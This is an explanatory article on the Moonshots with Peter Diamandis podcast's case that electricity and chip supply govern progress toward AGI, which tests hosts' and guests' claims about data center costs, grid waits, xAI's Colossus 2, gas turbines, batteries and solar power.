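# Energy, data centers and compute scaling on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis

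## The podcast and its case that energy and chips point to early AGI

*Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* is an American podcast about technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, energy, space and extending human life. Its hosts argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, is close. Much of their evidence comes from the money that technology companies spend on chips, the size of the data centers that house them, and the search for enough electricity to run them.

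Diamandis, born in 1961, studied engineering at MIT and medicine at Harvard. He founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions. The first offered $10 million for a privately built crewed spaceship, and a team won it in 2004. In 2012 he and the writer Steven Kotler published *Abundance*, which argues that technology and enterprise can raise living standards worldwide. The podcast continues that argument. It used to cover a wider range of topics; in November 2022 it was called Moonshots and Mindsets, and its 59th episode gave advice on writing a bestseller. By September 2026 it had reached episode 291 and was mostly about AI.

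### Hosts, episodes and transcripts

Three "moonshot mates" usually join Diamandis, and all three are investors or run companies, according to the show notes of Moonshots (2026). Dave Blundin founded the venture capital firm Link Ventures. Salim Ismail founded OpenExO, a business-transformation company, and is a partner in Exponential Venture Capital. Alexander Wissner-Gross is a physicist and computer scientist who says he has backed or advised more than 40 technology companies. Emad Mostaque, founder of Intelligent Internet, appeared on five of the eleven episodes released between mid-August and mid-September 2026.

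In the Moonshots news episodes, labeled "WTF just happened in Tech", the hosts go through the latest headlines together, usually for more than two hours. These episodes were weekly at first, but by late summer 2026 the hosts were recording about two a week. They may discuss a single figure for a minute before moving to the next story. The guest interviews vary more in length. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke on stage for 44 minutes in March 2026, and Elon Musk talked for about three hours at Tesla's Texas factory. Interviews give guests time to build a case, and the hosts prompted Schmidt and Musk more than they challenged them.

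Five episodes carry most of the argument about energy and chips:

| No. | Date | Guest or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | July 2025 | Schmidt on electricity as the limit on AI |
| 210 | November 2025 | Nvidia, the chip designer, and data centers in space |
| 220 | January 2026 | Musk on solar power, chips and AI satellites |
| 241 | March 2026 | Schmidt on the American power shortage |
| 280 | August 2026 | Ramez Naam, a clean-energy investor, on power for AI |

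Quotations from the show come from unofficial transcripts, which contain errors. The transcript of no. 183 gives Blundin's name as "Dave London" and does not label the speakers, so it is sometimes unclear which host is talking. The Singju Post (2026) labeled the speakers in its transcript of the Musk interview, and at least one passage matches an outside source. Fortune quoted Musk's remark about a future beyond "what people possibly could think of as abundance" in the same words. Diamandis's newsletter, *Metatrends*, is his own text, though some issues circulate as forwarded copies.

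### The chain from money to AGI

The argument has five steps: money buys chips, chips need power, powered chips provide compute (the calculating capacity used to make and run AI models), more compute makes models more capable, and models soon become capable enough to reach AGI. No single episode presents all five steps, so this summary combines the interviews and the newsletter.

The money is capital spending, meaning spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *The Moon Had It Coming* (2026), a newsletter issue from February, put Big Tech's spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion for the year, or about $1.8 billion a day. In the same issue, Diamandis asked whether the spending was a bubble and wrote that nobody would know for two or three years whether the revenue would come. He also described the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers,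 as spending because their competitors spend. That weakens the first link. Companies that fear their competitors may spend heavily whether AGI is three years away or thirty, so the total is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

Demand from paying customers would be better evidence, and one of the two hosts in no. 183 of Moonshots (2025) offered some from start-ups that use AI voices for customer service and sales. He said that a conversation is worth $10 to $1,000, while its computing costs 10 to 20 cents and uses two or three chips. He also said that about 10 million simultaneous phone calls should move to AI within a year or so. At that rate, phone calls alone would occupy 20 to 30 million chips. *The Moon Had It Coming* gives current world output as 20 million a year. The profit margin on each call looks enormous, but the host is an investor talking about companies in his own portfolio,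 and a few minutes earlier Schmidt had said of giant data centers that "the economics of these things are unproven".

The second link is measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and is the usual measure of a data center's size. Schmidt told the show in July 2025 that AI accelerates until it reaches its natural limit, which is electricity, not chips, and that the United States needs another 92 GW. Diamandis wrote in his newsletter of February 6, 2026, *Space GPUs, Humanoid Armies & Why China Wins Unless We Build Optimus*, that chip production grows exponentially while electricity output outside China stays flat. If both trends hold, chips must eventually sit idle for lack of power.

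Yet in *The Moon Had It Coming*, from the same month, Diamandis reports under the heading "The Chip Crisis" that chip supply cannot keep up with demand. Both shortages can be real, for different buyers or at different times. But anyone who calls electricity the one limit has to explain why chips are scarce too. Schmidt's remarks on China are consistent with chips also being a limit. He said China has plenty of electricity, so there will be a race if it gets the chips.

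Compute goes into training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Schmidt emphasized newer models that reason through a problem in many steps, which he said takes many orders of magnitude more computation than a simple answer. How much of this work a gigawatt can support depends on the chips, which keep improving. Wissner-Gross wrote in *Welcome to August 16, 2026* (2026), an issue of his daily newsletter The Innermost Loop, that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system generates up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per megawatt as the Blackwell generation.

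Gains of that size may not end the shortage, because demand may grow with them. A host in no. 183 asked Schmidt why investors were not putting as much money into chips a thousand times more efficient as into nuclear power. Schmidt answered that similar sums were going in, and that software had always used up whatever the hardware makers provided. By March 2026, in Moonshots' *Eric Schmidt* (2026), he and Diamandis were calling this the Jevons paradox: when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises. This forecast of demand holds only while somebody will pay for the extra computing, which is the same question that is open in the first link.

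Some measurements support the fourth link, from compute to capability. A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. But lower prediction error is not the same as being able to do a job, and Schmidt relied on a different argument. He said that mathematics and programming use small languages compared with human speech and are "scale free". He argued that a system can practice them against a clear objective, with no sensors and little outside data, so the main thing left to add is electricity. In July 2025 he expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year. That was about right, as OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The hosts discussed the news in no. 287.

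Much human work has no such clear objective, and Schmidt did not claim otherwise. He thought it nearly certain that every field would have specialized "savants" within five years. The real question, he said, was whether they would unify into something more general.

Diamandis makes a bolder case in Metatrends' *Solving Everything*, where he wrote that the impossible is becoming "a capacity problem, not a capability problem". He wrote that AI could then complete 15-minute tasks with 80 percent success, and he expected that length to reach two days by 2030, two years by 2035, and the equivalent of 113 million years of continuous work by 2050. This amounts to one doubling about every seven months for 25 years, or some 42 doublings, which is far more than a few years of data can support. The trend by itself also does not show that compute is the cause. To make that link, Diamandis cited a plan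 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to build a gigawatt of AI capacity every week, or 52 GW a year.

Speakers disagree about what counts as AGI, and their dates vary widely. They range from Schmidt's ten years for superintelligence (AI beyond the sum of what humans can do) to the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI is already here, which the hosts discussed in September 2026. The argument also depends on companies using all the compute they can get. In August the hosts discussed a pause by OpenAI in training its most advanced models, and a decision like that can stop progress even when power is available.

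Diamandis takes the building boom as a sign that AGI is near, while Schmidt sees electricity as the constraint on AI. If the shortage is as bad as Schmidt describes, it should delay AGI unless the data centers already running are enough or new supply comes quickly. This is why the show spends so much time on gas turbines, solar panels and satellites.

### The "innermost loop"

In programming, a loop is a set of instructions that the computer repeats, and one loop can sit inside another. The innermost loop runs most often, so removing work there usually speeds up the program more than removing the same amount elsewhere. On the show, "innermost loop" means the process on which all other progress depends. Wissner-Gross uses the phrase as the title of his newsletter, which he says reaches more than 100,000 readers.

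In the Musk interview, Diamandis said that energy "is the inner loop for everything right now", and he later asked about the innermost loop of everything Musk was building. Musk agreed that energy was the foundation and guessed that "the future currency will essentially just be wattage".

The hosts have also named other bottlenecks. Diamandis named compute as the final bottleneck in *Solving Everything*. When he and Wissner-Gross released a book-length essay with a similar title, Wissner-Gross wrote in The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything* that the final bottleneck was scarce expert attention, and that the remedy was artificial thinking whose price falls toward the cost of electricity. In his August 16, 2026 issue, he wrote that the bottleneck keeps changing, because capital floods into whatever is scarcest until something else becomes scarce. That month power was scarcest, and buyers were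 stripping engines from private jets to run data centers. The phrase "innermost loop" has also entered investment advice, and a machine-made summary of a 2026 Moonshots news episode mentions a strategy built around "innermost loop companies".

A shifting bottleneck is probably a more accurate explanation than a single dominant constraint, and it fits the simultaneous shortages of chips and power. It is also harder to disprove, because almost any shortage would fit it.

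Schmidt's account of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is closer to a loop in the programmer's sense. In March 2026 he asked his audience to imagine a company with a thousand AI researchers that switches on research agents. He said it could have perhaps a million agents, because they need electricity but no housing or pay. He said that people in San Francisco believe this will happen, but that it was not happening yet. If it does happen, the electricity supply will limit how many agents a company can run, and energy could reasonably be called a loop in that sense.

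### What the speakers stand to gain

Many of the people who make this case on the show also have a financial interest in it. In *Metatrends*, Diamandis lists Link-Exponential Ventures among the firms he cofounded. The show notes from early September 2026 include an invitation for listeners to apply to "Dave's and my new fund", with a link to Blundin's Link Ventures. One guest that month, Matt Pines, runs Physical Superintelligence, which Wissner-Gross founded.

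Musk's companies are involved in almost every part of the supply chain. Tesla sells batteries and solar equipment, and SpaceX launches rockets and builds data centers. On SpaceX's first earnings call, Musk announced that the company would add 6 to 8 GW of data centers in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that the plan would cost $300 billion to $500 billion, and they consider it realistic.

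Blum (2026) reports in *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* that Schmidt cofounded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, which is developing power plants and data centers in West Texas. Bolt will start with natural gas and add renewables, with nuclear power as a later goal. Schmidt is also chief executive and controlling owner of Relativity Space, a rocket maker that would gain if data centers moved into orbit. Just before he named electricity as the real constraint, he did tell the March 2026 audience that he had started a data center company.

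Philip Johnston, a guest on episode 285, is the founder and chief executive of Starcloud, which builds orbital data centers. He expects space to become the main location for AI computing within a decade, according to Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*. Naam is an investor at Planetary VC, according to The Pomp Podcast's *Why Elon Wants to Put Data Centers in Space*.

A speaker's financial interest in a claim does not make it false. Schmidt may well have founded Bolt because he already believed that electricity was scarce, and people who build power plants know things about turbines that commentators do not. But a company that sells power has a reason to talk about shortages, and a rocket company has a reason to argue that Earth is too crowded for data centers. Outsiders can check a price per gigawatt or a waiting time for turbines, but they cannot yet check a forecast of what AI will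 do in 2035.

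## What a gigawatt data center costs and what limits its construction

Diamandis (2026) wrote in *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't*, the newsletter issue that followed the Naam episode, that a one-gigawatt data center costs roughly $50 billion to build, including $35 billion for chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, use the same total. Schmidt also used it in March 2026, though he added that the figure depends on whose numbers you use.

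One independent estimate is lower, at about $38 billion per gigawatt. In *Colossus 2* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, puts the cost of Musk's Colossus 2 site in Memphis at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts (MW). Its estimate for a Huawei site in China has nearly the same cost per gigawatt, so Epoch AI is probably applying a standard rate rather than adding up what each owner paid.

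Part of the difference may come from what counts as a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts IT power, the power that the computing hardware needs. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to get a site's total, which includes cooling and other equipment. Speakers on the show rarely say whether they mean IT power or total power.

Diamandis put Big Tech's AI spending in 2026 at $650 billion, which would pay for 13 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt if all of it went to new sites. Schmidt told the March audience that 100 GW would cost $5 trillion over five years and that America could raise the money. That is $1 trillion a year, about 50% more than Diamandis's figure for 2026.

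Microsoft's recent contracts make such a jump more plausible. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 10 GW of contracts, worth over $300 billion, that the company signed in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Most of that capacity won't arrive until late 2027 and 2028, so current spending is a poor measure of how much computing is available now.

### Electricity prices and the cost of delay

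Electricity costs far less than construction. A 1 GW site running nonstop uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that costs $438 million a year, or $2.2 billion over five years, which is about 4 percent of the cost of building the site. Doubling the electricity price would raise that to about 9 percent.

Diamandis concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic would gladly pay twice the normal price for power they could have tomorrow. He then goes further and writes that each month of delay costs the AI labs more than a decade of cheap power would save. The second claim can be tested. Ten years of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour costs $4.4 billion, which is also what a lab would save over a decade by paying $50 instead of $100. The estimates by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give three values for a month of computing:

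| What 1 GW brings in | Per year | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rent | $12 billion | $1 billion |
| Rent for large sites available soon | up to $50 billion | up to $4.2 billion |
| A leading lab's sales of model output | over $100 billion | over $8.3 billion |

At ordinary rents, the claim is wrong by a factor of four. At the highest rents, the site roughly breaks even. The claim is clearly true only for a lab selling to its own customers. The estimate for that case comes from a simulation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models running on recent Nvidia chips, and it assumes that customers buy everything the site can produce at list prices.

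Delay also postpones most sales rather than eliminating them, because a data center that opens a month late can usually run a month longer. The certain loss is in the value of the chips, which falls by about $580 million a month if their $35 billion cost is spread over five years. So the claim holds for a sold-out lab that would lose customers to a competitor, but not for data centers in general. The weaker claim, that paying double for power is better than waiting, is much safer because the extra $438 million a year equals about two weeks' ordinary rent.

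### Chips or power

If money is available and electricity is cheap relative to chips, something physical must limit how fast data centers are built. Musk and Blundin disagreed about what it is in the interview of January 2026. Musk predicted that within nine to twelve months the limit would be "turning the chips on", according to The Singju Post. He was referring to transformers and cooling as well as power plants, all of which the chips need to run. Electricity may leave a plant at 100,000 to 300,000 volts, and transformers have to bring it down to several hundred volts at the racks. Data centers increasingly use liquid to remove the heat, and a burst pipe can ruin a billion dollars of equipment.

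Musk argued that chip output grows exponentially and power does not, and Diamandis made the same argument in his newsletter a month later. Blundin doubted that chip output would grow that fast. He put it at 20 million chips and guessed at 22 or 25 million the year after, because he saw no new factories coming. Nearly all the chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that Blundin said was far too worried about overbuilding. He also thought it inconceivable that anyone would leave such valuable chips switched off. If a large training site had no power for them, the owner could spread them among smaller sites to serve users and bring them back six months later.

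The two positions fit into one formula:

usable chips = the smaller of (chips made) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

The SemiAnalysis rent figures imply about 457,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2.2 kilowatts each, so 20 million chips need 44 GW. If only 30 GW of new power is ready, 13.6 million of them can run and the other 6.4 million must wait, so making more chips would not increase the number running. If 60 GW is ready, all 20 million can run, and extra power is of no use until factories produce more chips.

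In the 30 GW case, the waiting chips would be worth nearly $500 billion at Diamandis's prices. Blundin is surely right that their owners would try almost anything to use them. But Musk conceded that the chips would be turned on eventually, and claimed only that they could arrive faster than sites could take them. So the disagreement is about how long the wait would be and how fast chip output is growing.

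Musk repeated the forecast at Davos that month, saying the industry might produce more chips than it could turn on "maybe even later this year", Fortune reported. The high rents of August 2026 do not show whether chips or power are scarcer, because tenants pay for both together. Better evidence would be a stock of delivered chips without power, which would support Musk, or powered buildings without chips, which would support Blundin.

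Musk said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that power is the limit until computing moves into space, and that chips are the limit after that. He told Diamandis and Blundin that his companies would either hit a "chip wall" or have to build their own factory. Blundin suggested buying Intel for its buildings and machines, but Musk wanted a new plant. He bet that he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar inside it, because sealed boxes would protect the silicon wafers and the air in the room would not need to be as clean.

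Musk's chip factory project, which the hosts discussed in no. 242, is now called Terafab, and The Information has reported on the team he is building for it inside Tesla. The factory makes sense if Musk expects the power shortage to end before it is old, but it would be an odd investment if he thought power would always be the constraint.

### Colossus 2

Connecting to the grid can delay a data center even when its owner has money and is in a hurry. Colossus 2, Musk's data center in Memphis, belongs to his AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. High-voltage lines run past the building, but Musk said connecting to them takes a year, so xAI built its own power plant from gas turbines of 10 to 50 MW each.

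The turbines also could not react fast enough to sudden changes in demand. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and when they all pause for a tenth of a second, power demand collapses and then returns. Musk said the generators "want to blow up" when this happens. xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries to absorb the swings.

In the interview Musk forecast 1 GW at Colossus 2 by mid-January 2026 and 1.5 GW around April, not counting the older Colossus 1. On January 17 he posted that the site was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's estimates are also far below the forecast:

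| Date | Musk's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1,000 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 1,500 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | none | 946 MW |
| February 2027 | none | 1,531 MW (projected) |

Even with 40 percent added for cooling and other equipment, the site comes to about 335 MW, a third of Musk's January forecast. The power plant was also too small in February, when Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 27 turbines with about 495 MW of capacity. In July they counted 69 with more than 1.2 GW. SpaceX told investors in its share-sale filing that the first group of 110,000 processors used about 210 MW.

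Musk's date for the first gigawatt was therefore about five months too early, and his date for 1.5 GW will be about ten months too early if Epoch AI's projection is right. Epoch AI's numbers are uncertain too, since another of its pages lists the site at 1,246 MW instead of 946 MW. Its November 2026 ranking puts Colossus 2 second in IT power, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW.

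Even so, xAI built quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, it took six months to build the first 200 MW of cooling, while a comparable project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months. Capacity then roughly quadrupled between January and June. A builder willing to generate its own power can evidently avoid a one-year wait for the grid, though not as fast as Musk said.

Even after chips are switched on, they may do much less work than they could. The Information reported that xAI was using about 11 percent of the theoretical calculating power of some 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a competitor said that most companies struggle to pass 40 percent, but called 11 percent appallingly low. Running chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so the figure does not mean that 89 percent of them were off. Going from 11 to 40 percent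 would give xAI more than three times the useful computing from the same chips, and would cost less than getting the same increase by building a new power plant to run more chips.

xAI also had capacity to spare. Anthropic, a competitor, now uses Colossus 1 to run its models for customers, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that the site, with over 220,000 chips, may have had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot Grok needed. The agreements date from May 2026, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found them in SpaceX's filing. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 as well.

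This is good evidence for Blundin's view that chips with power get used, but weaker evidence that demand is secure. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can be cancelled with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX bears most of the long-term risk.

### The 92-gigawatt shortage

Schmidt told the March audience that the United States has the universities, the talent and investors willing to fund almost anything, but is short of electricity. He said he had told Congress of an estimated 92 GW shortage by 2030 (The Singju Post, 2026). Closing that gap would take about 60 nuclear plants of 1.5 GW each, and he said the country was building one or none.

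Schmidt testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in April 2025. The 92 GW figure is not in his written testimony, though he may have given it aloud at the hearing. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2025) mentions plans for single data centers of 1 to 5 GW, and even 10 GW, and says that computing could need 100 times more energy. Without knowing who made the 92 GW estimate, nobody can tell whether it covers data centers alone or all new demand, or which power plants it assumes will open by 2030.

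The 92 GW figure is also hard to reconcile with Schmidt's statement in the same conversation that data centers would use 10 percent of American power. Musk puts average American power use at about half a terawatt, or 500 GW. If data centers used an extra 92 GW around the clock, that would be 18 percent of the total. Diamandis cites a forecast by EPRI, an electricity research institute, that the share could reach 20 percent, but only by 2035.

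For demand to reach the forecast 92 GW by 2030, companies would also have to spend much more each year. Building data centers that use that much power would cost $4.6 trillion, or seven years of spending at the 2026 rate.

The energy analyst Amory Lovins has argued that forecasts of this kind have overshot before. They could overshoot again because a developer can ask several utilities to power the same project, and each utility may count the request as future demand. Construction is a more reliable guide than requests. Epoch AI tracks only planned sites where construction has begun, and the five largest should reach a combined 9.1 GW of IT power by 2028. Many smaller sites will add to this total, so a large shortage is plausible, but the 92 GW figure is a guess because no one has produced the calculation behind it.

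Schmidt also makes a weaker claim than "electricity, not chips." Earlier in the March conversation, he said of the boom, "Everybody's out of hardware, everyone's out of electricity."

### Plenty of power, too few chips

China has abundant energy, but American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. If electricity were the only limit, China should have the largest AI data centers. Musk similarly predicts in Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy* (2026) that China will end up with far more AI compute than everyone else if present trends continue.

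So far the opposite is true. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They inferred its capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and estimated which Huawei chips were available to fill it. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million, about 14 times as many.

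Power use explains only part of that gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 MW, so Colossus 2 uses between five and six times as much. Colossus 2 also gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt, because Nvidia's chips are more efficient. Horinger is probably small because chips are scarce, not because Inner Mongolia has no spare electricity. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, which together would provide only about three-fifths of Colossus 2's computing power.

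A shortage of memory is a large part of Huawei's problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then the speed of each chip should start to matter more than the supply of memory. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, counting both the number of chips and their speed.

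*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026), however, argues that China's vast construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Parts of the United States are short of power, while spare electricity makes inefficient chips more tolerable because a company can run more of them. But China is short of chips, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

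### Waiting for the grid and for the neighbors

Diamandis calls the grid "the bottleneck today". He writes that the interconnection queue (the wait to join the grid) has grown from 15 months twenty years ago to 45 months. In Texas, whose grid he calls the fastest in the country, a new request for hundreds of megawatts may not be met before 2031 or 2032.

The 45-month wait seems to apply to new power plants, while the Texas dates are for large users such as data centers. Both waits are far longer than the six months xAI needed for its first 200 MW. The figures come from Diamandis's conversation with Naam, who has a business interest in these waits. His company, Agentic, has 10 GW of sites that qualify for a faster connection in return for drawing less power when the grid is strained.

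Local opposition can add to the delay. Diamandis writes that 71 percent of Americans oppose data centers in their area, a larger share than oppose a nearby nuclear plant, but he does not name the poll. When he told Musk that people feared data centers would raise the cost of living, Musk replied that they were "not entirely wrong".

Opposition had already affected the design of Colossus 2. After protests in Memphis, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have expected faster approval there. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups, the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits, according to Cleanview. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, but the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite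 images from mid-May.

That month the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, which had let xAI avoid a year's wait for the grid. xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

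## Where the power would come from: gas, solar, nuclear and orbit

The newsletter issue in which Diamandis summed up the Naam episode compares sources of power by what a watt of capacity costs to build and how long a buyer must wait for it:

| Source | Building cost per watt | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | none given | 7 years |
| Interruptible grid connection | none given | 12 to 18 months |
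| Solar with batteries | $6 | about 12 months |
| New nuclear, United States | $15 | 2030 or later for small reactors |
| New nuclear, China | $4 | none given |

The wait for power matters more than its cost. Even at $15 per watt, a 1 GW reactor costs $15 billion, less than a third of the price of the data center it would serve.

### Gas turbines

A gas turbine for power generation is a jet engine that turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. A data center owner with a pipeline nearby can run turbines on site and do without the grid, an arrangement engineers call behind-the-meter power. Diamandis calls gas a bridge to other power sources, but says the turbines are sold out.

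The manufacturers' figures point to a wait of three to five years for a gas turbine, not seven. In July, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reported lead times of three years or more at Siemens Energy.

The queue is getting longer, though. GE Vernova had 83 GW of gas orders and reservations at the end of 2025. According to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), it expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, and its average price per kilowatt will be almost 50 percent higher than in 2025. Only about a fifth of its gas customers run data centers. If orders keep outrunning production, the seven-year figure could prove right.

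Smaller turbines also have backlogs, and new suppliers have appeared. Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, turned its engine design into a 42 MW turbine. Crusoe, a data center builder, ordered 29 of them in December 2025 for $1.25 billion, or about $1 per watt before installation and fuel. At that price the turbines add about 2 percent to the cost of a data center, so buyers can tolerate a 50 percent increase in the turbine price.

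Pollution may be the harder limit. According to ServerNews, Musk's AI business could be fined $6.1 million over its construction in Mississippi, which is less than five hours' ordinary rent on a 1 GW site. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost far more.

### Spare room on the grid

Utilities build power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so some of that equipment sits idle for most of the year. "There's a ton of excess headroom on the grid," one industry speaker told Fortune (2026). A data center that agrees to draw less power when demand peaks, known as an interruptible load, can use that headroom before anyone builds new plants.

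*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that the existing grid nationwide had room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption, 126 GW at 1 percent, and 215 GW at 5 percent. The title of the Naam episode mentions 200 GW. If that figure refers to room on the existing grid, the new users would have to give up almost 5 percent of their consumption.

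The trade looks very good for a data center. One percent of a year's ordinary rent on 1 GW is $120 million, while a month of delay costs $1 billion in rent. Batteries could supply power during the cuts. Tesla is supplying 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries to a solar project for Meta in Wyoming for roughly $200 million, according to Teslarati's *Zuckerberg’s Meta taps Musk’s Tesla for massive clean energy project*. That is $125 per kilowatt-hour, so four hours of backup for a 1 GW site would cost $500 million, or 1 percent of the site's cost.

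The main weakness of the national estimates is that they don't show whether particular wires can carry the spare power to a given site. The Duke study did not model the limits of individual lines. A reader of the magazine Works in Progress pointed out in a comment that the constraint is usually a specific conductor, transformer or substation at a specific hour. Spare capacity in Ohio, for example, can't supply a site in Texas whose local substation is full.

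Texas has gone furthest in putting the idea into practice. ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, reports that by mid-2026 large users had asked to connect more than 438 GW, five times the state's record demand of 85.5 GW. Nearly 90 percent of the requests came from data centers, and many of those projects will never be built. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it. Under rules that the state's utility commission approved on June 18, it now studies them in batches.

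The rules also offer customers two ways to connect to the grid sooner. They can build their own generators, so that they need less power from the grid, or they can connect before all the new lines are ready if they let ERCOT cut their consumption whenever local lines are overloaded.

Diamandis writes that interruptible status shortens the wait from 5–7 years to 12–18 months. That is possible for some projects but optimistic for most. The interruptible route can't start until ERCOT has changed its computer systems, which will take 8–12 months according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Projects in the first batch had to submit their studies by July 10, 2026, and will learn in spring 2027 how much power they can have. Anyone who first heard of the rule from the August 20 newsletter had already missed that deadline and must wait for the next batch, which opens in summer 2027.

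Even projects already under way may not fully qualify for guaranteed treatment. At the June 18 meeting, a lawyer for one developer complained that 250 MW of a project was eligible and another 150 MW was not. The commission approved the rules without granting the lawyer's request, according to *Texas Approves Batch Zero Rules and Speed to Power Framework (PCLR)* by Sharma Frank (2026), who campaigned for the interruptible route.

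Diamandis also says that the federal energy regulator, FERC, sent letters telling six other grids to adopt the Texas rule. FERC actually ordered the six grid operators to justify or change their own rules for large users. Service for flexible users is one of five topics in the orders, and FERC said that a single solution would not suit every grid. The operators at first had 60 days to answer, but FERC extended the deadline to mid-November (Howland, 2026).

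### Can batteries double American electricity?

Musk makes a much larger claim about the same idle capacity. In The Singju Post's transcript, he puts peak American output at 1.1 terawatts (1,100 GW) and average use at half a terawatt. He says the country could double its yearly energy output without building new power plants if batteries charged at night and discharged during the day.

The division is correct, but 1.1 terawatts is roughly what all American power plants could produce together under good conditions. Demand peaked at a record of about 760 GW in July 2025, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. To average 1.1 terawatts, every plant would have to run at full power all year. Solar panels stop at night and wind turbines stop in calm weather, and batteries can't change that. Nuclear plants already run more than 90 percent of the time.

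Most of the extra electricity would therefore have to come from gas and coal plants, which would burn more fuel and have less time for maintenance. If efficient gas plants supplied all of it, they would need about 30 trillion cubic feet of gas a year, or roughly three-quarters of American production.

Storing half a terawatt of output over an eight-hour night would take 4,000 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost $500 billion at the price of Tesla's Wyoming batteries. That is less than Big Tech plans to spend on AI in 2026, so the country could afford it, but Musk's "without incremental capital expenditure" can only refer to the power plants. Much of the idle capacity is also in spring and fall, and batteries that fill every night and empty every day cannot carry April's surplus into August. Many power lines would also need work to carry far more electricity.

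Batteries can still help the grid deliver more energy, and data centers suit them unusually well. Because data centers run around the clock, they use idle capacity at night without storage and need batteries only for the peaks. That might add 100 to 200 GW, if the Duke estimates are right, compared with the 500 GW or more that Musk claims.

### Solar with batteries, and the problem of winter

Solar panels cost $100 per watt in 1975 and 8 cents now, according to Diamandis. Naam attributes the fall to Wright's law, under which cost drops by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. For solar he puts it at 30 percent, so after *n* doublings:

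new price = old price × 0.7ⁿ

Naam thinks four to six doublings remain, so he does not expect another thousandfold drop in the price of solar panels. Four doublings would multiply the price by 0.24 and six by 0.12, making panels about 4 to 8 times cheaper.

Each doubling also takes more panels than the last. The world has installed roughly 3 terawatts of solar so far, and four doublings would bring the total to 48. Musk puts China's solar manufacturing capacity at 1.5 terawatts a year. At that rate the four doublings would take 30 years, and they will come sooner only if manufacturing capacity keeps growing.

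Cheaper panels would not help data centers much, as the show's main example makes clear. Diamandis writes that the United Arab Emirates "built" a plant that supplies 1 GW around the clock from 5 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, at $6 per watt. Masdar, the state-owned developer, announced the project in January 2025, broke ground late that year and planned to start supplying power in 2027, so the $6 Diamandis cited in August 2026 was a budget figure rather than a final cost. The schedule is also longer than the 12 months he gives for solar projects, though this one is exceptionally large.

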